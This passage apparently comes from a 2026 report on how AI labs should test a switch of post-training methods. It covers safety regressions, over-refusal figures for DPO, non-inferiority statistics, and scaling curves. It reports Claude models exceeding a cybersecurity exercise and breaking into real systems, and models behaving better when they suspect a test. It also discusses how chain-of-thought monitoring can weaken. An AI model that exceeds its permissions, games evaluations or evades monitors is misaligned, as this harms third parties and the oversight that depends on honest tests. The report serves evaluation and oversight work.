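More recent tests have not produced a consistent winner. In their study of changing tasks, Karouzos and colleagues also trained models to respond safely to questions about cybercrime and tested them on questions about violence. SFT on a stronger model's responses gave OLMo 3 a safety score of 99.8% on cybercrime and 95.6% on violence. Adding DPO with the same data cut these scores to 74.5% and 63.1%. KTO and ORPO caused no such drop, nor did DPO on Llama. The researchers suggest that DPO can overwrite what a model learned in SFT, but they did not test whether likelihood displacement was the cause.

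*Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) also found that the effect of adding DPO after SFT depends on the model. These are the rates of refusal for three of the models it tested:

| Model | Harmful requests, SFT | Harmful requests, SFT and DPO | Harmless requests, SFT | Harmless requests, SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 92.8% | 96.2% | 22.0% | 31.3% |
| Qwen 3B | 92.8% | 86.1% | 22.6% | 17.9% |
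| ALLaM | 92.3% | 88.1% | 16.5% | 16.3% |

DPO made Llama refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless, and made Qwen refuse fewer of both. Neither model clearly got better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. ALLaM got worse at this, since it refused fewer harmful requests and about as many harmless ones as before. A lab that measured only responses to harmful requests would have thought DPO helped Llama and missed the increase in refusals of harmless requests.

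*When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) compared DPO with methods that directly adjust a model's internal activity. Given the same supervision, two kinds of jailbreak succeeded least often against models trained with DPO. Further training on harmless data could weaken this protection, though DPO's remained the strongest of the methods tested. Any lab that adds training after its safety stage would need to repeat the safety tests afterward.

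DPO sometimes fails to change a model's responses. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes three attempts to use it to stop the small Portuguese model of that name from complying with harmful requests. In one attempt, the model learned to rank almost every training pair correctly, but the responses it wrote did not change. Ranking two given responses is a different skill from producing the better one, so success on DPO's training measure is not evidence of safe behaviour.

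*GSPR* (2025) trained a model to classify content as safe or unsafe. SFT alone did poorly, while PPO and GRPO performed about equally well. This tested a safety filter, and a chatbot's own behaviour may respond differently. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) gave its SFT baseline more compute and different training examples to see whether it could better balance safety against refusals. Neither change helped, and the baseline's performance depended mainly on the learning rate. An untuned baseline can therefore distort comparisons of safety as well as capability.

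### What remains untested at frontier scale

Nearly all these safety experiments used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. "More RLHF, More Trust?" predicts similar trends in larger models but did not test any. Likelihood displacement follows from DPO's loss and could occur at any size, but its effect on refusals in a frontier model is unknown. No one has repeated Li's reversal in ranking between 3 and 7 billion parameters in another model family, or shown which ranking would hold at several hundred billion.

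No leading lab discussed so far has published a frontier-scale comparison of two optimisers on the same safety data. OpenAI's controlled test of safe completions came closest in design, but it changed the training examples and the reward, not the optimiser. Ai2's Tülu 3 offers the best public evidence on DPO in a very large model. Its safety score fell during the DPO stage even at 405 billion parameters, but without a PPO run on the same data, we cannot tell whether another optimiser would have avoided the decline.

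## What a disciplined decision to switch would require

Because published comparisons leave so much untested, a lab considering a switch has to produce much of the evidence itself. It can do this in seven steps: state the reason for switching, tune both methods equally, repeat the runs, test at several scales, check safety separately, release in stages, and record the decision.

### State the reason and the result that would refuse it

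A lab's reason for switching determines what it has to show. If it wants a better model, the new method has to beat the old one by enough to justify the effort of switching. If it wants to save compute, the new method only has to use less and perform about as well.

Before the first run, the lab should write down its main measure, the smallest gain that would justify switching, the largest loss of safety it would accept, and the result that would make it keep the old method. For example, a lab might decide to replace GRPO if a new algorithm comes within 1 point of GRPO's accuracy while using at most 70% of GRPO's compute. It would keep GRPO if the new algorithm missed either target, if any of three runs collapsed, or if the new model failed a safety test.

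Writing this down first stops the lab from choosing its benchmark after seeing which one favours the new method. It also settles what to do when the evidence conflicts. OpenAI had no such rule in April 2025, when its A/B test looked good but some expert testers felt uneasy. The plan should name who can stop the switch, and an inconclusive result should mean keeping the old method. Otherwise a lab could get a new method approved by running a test too small to find a problem.

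### Tune both methods equally and repeat the runs

Apple and Duke's experiments showed how much better a new method can look when the baseline is untuned. The lab should therefore tune the learning rate and other settings separately for each method, using different data from the final test.

Equal tuning can mean an equal number of settings or an equal amount of compute. For Tülu 3, one PPO run used about 14 times as much compute as one DPO run, so the same compute would have allowed about 14 DPO settings for each PPO setting. Comparing the methods at equal compute is fair if the lab wants to save compute, but not if it wants to find out which method can produce the better model. The lab should also record how sensitive each method is to its settings, because a method that works only after a long search will need another search when the base model changes.

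Scores can differ by several points between seeds, so both methods need repeated runs. Three runs of each is a reasonable minimum on small models. The lab should also check that changing the seed changes the order of the training data, since a fault there undermined many of the repeated runs in Li's study.

### Predict what happens at larger scale

Small experiments are useful only if they predict large ones. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, tested how well they do this in a study that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and regularly measured the share it solved of 1,000 held-out problems. They then fitted a curve to the results:

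$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

Here $R(C)$ is the share of problems solved after using compute $C$, and $R_0$ is the share at the start. $A$ is the ceiling the model would approach with unlimited compute. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. A method can therefore be better because it has a higher ceiling or because it approaches its ceiling faster.

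The difference matters because a fast method can have a low ceiling. In an invented example, two methods both start at 30% and have $B = 1$. The fast method has a ceiling of 50% and a midpoint of 1,000 GPU-hours, and the slow one has a ceiling of 60% and a midpoint of 3,000 GPU-hours.

| GPU-hours | Fast method | Slow method |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40.0% | 37.5% |
| 3,000 | 45.0% | 45.0% |
| 9,000 | 48.0% | 52.5% |
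| 27,000 | 49.3% | 57.0% |

A lab that stopped testing at 1,000 GPU-hours would choose the fast method, which would be the wrong choice if it planned to train for 27,000. Khatri and colleagues saw this pattern in real runs, where small batches of prompts looked better early on but larger batches overtook them as compute grew. Allowing longer responses also slowed progress at first but raised the maximum performance training could reach.

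Their predictions were accurate for stable recipes. Curves fitted to the first 8,000 GPU-hours closely matched the results up to 16,000, and a curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours of their largest run matched the results up to 100,000. For Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 hours predicted performance up to 45,000. On the largest run, their curve put the ceiling at 0.645, close to where the model levelled off, whereas a power law fitted to the same data predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem.

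The ceiling varied by up to 0.015 across three repeated runs, so the team treats differences below 0.02 as not meaningful. Using higher numerical precision in the output layer, as MiniMax had also done, raised the ceiling much more than that, from 0.52 to 0.61. CISPO and GSPO also had much higher ceilings than DAPO.

But the effect of a change depended on the rest of the recipe. When the team replaced CISPO's loss with DAPO's in its finished recipe, performance approached about the same ceiling, only more slowly. A lab should therefore test a new method inside the recipe it intends to use, because a gain over a weak baseline may disappear there.

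Each of these predictions extended the curve of a single model, so the study doesn't show that results from an 8-billion-parameter model can predict those of a much larger one. Li's ranking of methods changed between 3 and 7 billion parameters, although the scoring rule explained much of the change. A lab needs curves at two or more model sizes, and should trust a ranking more if it holds at each of them. Early curves also may not reveal a later collapse. The team's first recipe, which resembled GRPO, became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours.

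*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that predictions of performance at up to twice the compute were highly reliable in mathematics but varied more in coding and planning. It also notes that performance usually levels off too late for most teams to see it. A simpler curve, in which performance rises with the logarithm of compute, fitted the early results about as well. That curve has no ceiling, so a team that can't train long enough to see a plateau may be able to predict which method will lead at twice the compute, but not which will eventually be better.

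Finally, the curves measure success on problems like those in the training data. Khatri and colleagues' small-batch runs stopped improving on other benchmarks while their scores on held-out training problems were still rising. A curve for problem-solving also can't predict how often a model will do something harmful.

### Test whether safety has got worse

An ordinary statistical test is badly suited to checking that a new model is as safe as the old one. It assumes there is no difference, and a small test will usually fail to disprove this even when the new model is worse. A non-inferiority test instead assumes that the new model is worse by at least a margin fixed beforehand. The lab may switch only if the results rule this out.

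Suppose the old model gives a harmful response to 2% of a set of test prompts, and the lab will not accept an increase of 1 percentage point or more. The lab wants at most a 5% chance of approving a model that is worse by the full margin (one-sided 5% significance), and an 80% chance of approving one that is exactly as safe as the old model (80% power). If $p$ is the failure rate and $m$ the margin, the number of prompts for each model is approximately

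$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 0.842)^2 \times 2\,p\,(1-p)}{m^2} = \frac{6.18 \times 2 \times 0.02 \times 0.98}{0.01^2} \approx 2{,}400$$

The number 1.645 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.842 from the 80% power. Once it has the results, the lab takes the difference between the two failure rates and adds 1.645 standard errors. The new model passes if this upper limit is below 1 point. If the old model fails on 48 of 2,400 prompts, these are three possible outcomes:

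| New model's failures | Failure rate | Increase, points | Upper limit, points | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 2.0% | 0 | 0.66 | Passes |
| 55 | 2.3% | 0.29 | 0.98 | Passes |
| 60 | 2.5% | 0.50 | 1.20 | Does not pass |

The last row shows why the choice of test matters. The data are consistent with an increase in the failure rate of more than a percentage point, but an ordinary test would find no significant difference between 48 failures and 60, and a lab could report that safety had not changed. With only 200 prompts per model and four failures each, the upper limit on the increase would be 2.3 percentage points, so the failure rate could have more than doubled even though the two scores were identical.

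Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports election integrity results slightly lower than those of Claude Opus 5 but within the margin of error. The decline could be due to chance, but with an upper limit, readers would also know how large it could be.

The choice of margin is a judgement about harm, not a statistical one. A margin of 1 point on a 2% failure rate allows the number of failures to rise by almost half. That might be acceptable for mildly rude responses, but not for instructions that help someone build a weapon. Stricter margins require more prompts. Halving the margin to 0.5 points would take about 9,700 prompts per model, and testing for a harm that occurs on 0.1% of prompts, with a margin of 0.05 points, would take about 49,000. For the rarest harms, no feasible set of prompts is large enough, as Kaur calculated for red-teaming.

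A lab also has to test each kind of harm separately, because an average can hide a decline. Opus 5.5 improved on Opus 5 in long conversations about biological weapons but got worse in conversations about tracking and surveillance. If a lab tests ten independent kinds of harm with 80% power each, a new model that is exactly as safe as the old one has only an 11% chance of passing all ten. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 5,200 prompts for each kind.

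Several other precautions keep the test honest:

- The prompts need to be independent. Ten paraphrases of one request provide much less information than ten different requests.
- The grader needs checking against human judgements. If it misses half of all failures, a true increase of 1.6 points will look like 0.8.
- The lab needs a similar test for over-refusal.
- The lab should keep a fixed safety standard as well as comparing each model with the last. Three switches that each added 0.9 points would raise a failure rate from 2% to 4.7%.

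### Comparing methods takes repeated training

A lab can use the 2,400 prompts to check whether one trained model is about as safe as another, which is enough to decide whether to release the new model. Deciding whether to use the new method for every future model requires more evidence, because another run with a different seed might be more or less safe.

If $k$ is the number of runs of each method and $s$ is the standard deviation of the true failure rate between runs, the standard error of the difference between the methods is

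$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{k}\left(s^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{n}\right)}$$

Suppose $s$ is 0.5 points. With one run of each method, $s$ alone contributes a standard error of 0.71 points, however many prompts the lab uses. Even if the two models had identical scores, the upper limit would be 1.16 points, above the 1-point margin. With 2,400 prompts per model, the lab would need about five runs of each method to have an 80% chance of passing an equally safe new method.

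Some safety measurements vary far more than this. In the earlier study of 25 data recipes, the seed accounted for a standard deviation of 2.1 points in the jailbreak success rate. With that much variation, testing against a 1-point margin would take more than 50 runs of each method. No lab will do this with a large model. A lab could instead repeat runs on small models with a wider margin, then test the one large model thoroughly and make no claim about the method's safety in general.

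### Look for behaviour that fixed prompts miss

A fixed set of prompts covers only situations that someone thought to include. It is a particularly poor guide to how agents will behave, because they can take hundreds of steps and change their surroundings as they work.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise that required finding a protected piece of data on a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards Anthropic uses for general release. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. Chat prompts about hacking would not have tested for this, because the failure depended on the model having tools, a goal and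 internet access.

Other failures are much harder to find. After three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems, Anthropic discovered that its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had left some transcripts out, and it found a fourth incident among those. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a wider search of about 481 million transcripts, which found no others as severe. Most of those transcripts would have offered no opportunity for such a break-in, so the risk can't be taken as four in 481 million. The episode shows that a lab needs to search the records of its training and testing as well as run new tests.

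Before switching methods, a lab should give the old and new models the same long tasks with the same tools, and have people and automated attackers adapt to what each model does. It should also search for new kinds of failure before deciding which kinds to count, and can then add any it finds to the fixed tests for the next switch.

### Account for models that suspect a test

A new method can make a model look safer by making it better at recognising tests. Suppose two models misbehave in 4% of cases when they don't suspect a test, and never when they do. If the old model suspects half of the tests, its measured rate is 2%. If the new one suspects 80% of them, its rate is 0.8%. The new model would pass a non-inferiority test, although it would behave no better than the old one in ordinary use.

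In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 had improved on most alignment measures over its predecessor, and that suspicion of being tested appeared in its outputs significantly more often than in those of earlier models. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the model recognising the tests.

In 96% of episodes in one UK AISI test before its November release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether someone was evaluating it, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity during automated audits and counted only cases where awareness of a test seemed to shape one of the model's choices. By this stricter measure, the share was 43% for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

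Those figures come from the model's system card, as quoted in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). cheema's main criticism is that Anthropic measured how common this awareness is but gave little or no estimate of how it changes the model's behaviour. A lab comparing two methods needs that estimate most of all, because a difference in suspicion between the two models would not matter if suspicion had no effect on behaviour.

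A lab can estimate how much a model's suspicion of being tested affects its behaviour by raising or lowering that suspicion and measuring the change, as OpenAI and Apollo Research did when they edited models' reasoning. Comparing two models only on the cases where neither voices suspicion is easier but less reliable, because a model may suspect a test without mentioning it, and the tests that arouse no suspicion may differ from the others in more ways than realism. Replaying tasks from real use also helps.

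A model's suspicion that a setting is simulated does not excuse bad behaviour either. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated AISI's exercise in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend counting such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure, even when the model describes the setting as a simulation in its reasoning.

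### Check that the model's reasoning stays readable

A lab can have one model read another's written reasoning, known as its chain of thought, and flag signs of bad intentions. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues from several leading labs and institutes proposed that developers measure how well this monitoring works and consider the result when deciding how to train a model and whether to deploy it.

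The proposal is relevant to switching methods because training can make a model's reasoning less informative. Reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer gives the model no reason to keep its reasoning in plain English. A penalty on length may lead it to skip important steps. Rewarding reasoning for looking acceptable may teach the model to leave out what it is doing. Even a reward on the final answer alone can have this effect, because the same weights produce both the reasoning and the answer.

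Korbak and colleagues want labs to weigh the readability of a model's reasoning against other considerations. They suggest that a lab might go back to an earlier checkpoint if readability declines during training. But if supervising the reasoning directly made a model much better aligned and its reasoning only slightly less readable, the lab might reasonably accept that loss. They also warn that a firm commitment to preserve readable reasoning could rule out better safety methods.

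At least part of this is easy to measure. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) provides a prompt that lets any capable language model rate how legible and how complete another model's reasoning is. A lab could use it throughout training on the models produced by both methods. But a high rating doesn't prove that a monitor would catch misbehaviour, so the lab should also give both models tasks on which they could cheat and compare how often a monitor notices.

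Such checks may become less useful as models learn to do more without writing anything down. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than UK AISI had expected. But *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) found that training directly for monitorability made several models easier to monitor. It is unclear whether the improvement would survive further training, so a lab that changes its method afterwards would have to measure monitorability again.

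### Release in stages and keep a way back

Testing before release will miss some faults. A lab can limit the damage by extending access gradually, from a small internal group to volunteers, then to a small share of users, then to everyone. Each stage needs its own measurements and a set limit beyond which the lab stops the release. The measurements need to include more than approval ratings, which were not enough to catch the problem with the GPT-4o update.

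A stage can reveal rare harms only if it includes enough conversations. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a harm that occurs once in 100,000 conversations, a lab needs about 300,000 conversations and a reliable way to recognise the harm. A large chatbot reaches that number quickly, but a test with a few hundred volunteers will reveal only common faults.

Internal use needs a safety check too, because a lab's own agents may have access to its code, computers and models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes a review process before internal deployment.

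To reverse a switch, a lab needs more than the old model's saved weights. It has to be able to serve the old model at full scale. That ability let OpenAI restore the previous GPT-4o in about a day. The lab should also keep the old training pipeline working until the new method has produced at least one sound model. If the new model proves faulty and other models were distilled from it, the lab has to find and check those too. These measures don't help with open-weight models, because a lab can't recall a model that people have downloaded.

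### Record the decision

The lab should record its original plan, every setting it tried, the score of every run, and the runs that failed. It should also record disagreements and who resolved them. If it switched because the new method was cheaper or easier to organise, it should state that plainly in the record.

Detailed records also let a lab investigate faults discovered much later. The fourth incident that Anthropic found in August 2026 had happened in January, and the company could identify it only because it still had the transcripts.

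The record should also include a review date. Ai2's case for DPO depended on its data, base models and team size, any of which can change. A lab should repeat at least part of the comparison when it changes its base model or main source of training data.

### What current rules require after a training change

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) has some of the most specific requirements. The Code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter, which covers the most capable models, requires signatories to assess a model's risks fully before putting it on the market. They must also run lighter evaluations at points they define during development, such as after a certain amount of training compute.

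Signatories must also explain in a report to regulators why they consider the model's risks acceptable. They must update the report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that this explanation has been materially undermined, and the Code gives further post-training as a possible cause. A lab that deliberately makes such a change must finish the new assessment before making the changed model available.

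California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) requires developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. It covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, counting those used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Large developers must also publish how they decide whether a modification is substantial.

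Companies' own frameworks leave them more discretion. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers every frontier model the company plans to release, but it covers incremental updates only if they bring unexpectedly large increases in capability. It would probably not cover an update whose new post-training method made an existing model more sycophantic but no more capable, although OpenAI has since added separate launch checks for sycophancy.

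Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 under its Responsible Scaling Policy and its Frontier Compliance Framework, and compared the model with earlier ones. The August *Risk Report* considers how the company trained its models more than most such documents do. It argues that Anthropic's training processes are somewhat unlikely to have produced severe hidden misalignment, and that experience with earlier models makes such misalignment unlikely in the current ones. A new training method would weaken both arguments, since the company would have less experience with it. One limitation the report lists is that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes. In September, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low, because the cybersecurity incidents had made the company less certain.

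These rules and frameworks all concern the finished model or its risks. None requires a lab to compare its new training method with the old one, so a lab could comply with all of them and still not know whether the switch made its models less safe.

### Match the evidence to the stakes

The obvious objection to this procedure is that it requires too much compute. Khatri and colleagues tested reversing each of the eight design choices in their final recipe, using 16,000 GPU-hours per run. Running each test three times would take 384,000 GPU-hours, almost four times as much as their largest training run. No lab can do this for every idea, and the base model might be out of date by the time the tests finished.

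But a lab can decide whether to switch by comparing the whole old recipe with the whole new one, without a full set of ablations. Three runs of each at 4,000 GPU-hours, roughly the size Khatri and colleagues used to screen their ideas, would take 24,000 GPU-hours. That is about a quarter of the compute for one 100,000-hour run, and a smaller share of the total if the lab uses the method for several models. If the new method halves the compute needed for such a run, its first use saves 50,000 GPU-hours, about twice what the comparison took.

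How much evidence a lab needs also depends on how much harm a mistake could do and how easily the lab could undo it.

| Change | If it goes wrong | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| New optimiser for a small research model | The lab retrains the model | Tuned comparison, standard safety tests |
| New method for a chatbot the lab hosts | The lab can restore the old model, but many people may have used the faulty one | The above, plus repeated runs, scaling curves, non-inferiority tests and a staged release |
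| New method for a large open-weight model | The lab can't recall the model | The above, except that staged release offers no way back, plus outside red-teaming without any filters |
| New rewards for an agent with access to real systems | The agent may do damage that nobody can undo | All the tests above, plus long agent tasks, checks for test awareness and readable reasoning, and close monitoring |

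The last row concerns rewards because changing what a model learns to pursue is more likely to affect safety than finding a faster way to pursue the same thing. OpenAI's trouble with GPT-4o began with new rewards. Changing the optimiser can also affect safety, as DPO's effect on refusals shows, so a lab that changes only the optimiser can test less but shouldn't skip the safety tests.

Safety tests on the finished model are the hardest step to justify skipping, because running a few thousand prompts costs very little compared with training a large model. Repeated training is the expensive part, but a lab can do most of it on small models.

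When even a small comparison is too expensive, a lab can treat its first large run as the experiment. It would predict the run's progress from whatever smaller runs it has, check the model's capability and safety at fixed points, and return to the old method if the results fell outside preset limits. This is riskier than testing first, because a team that has spent half its budget will be reluctant to stop. Someone outside that team should therefore have authority to stop the run.
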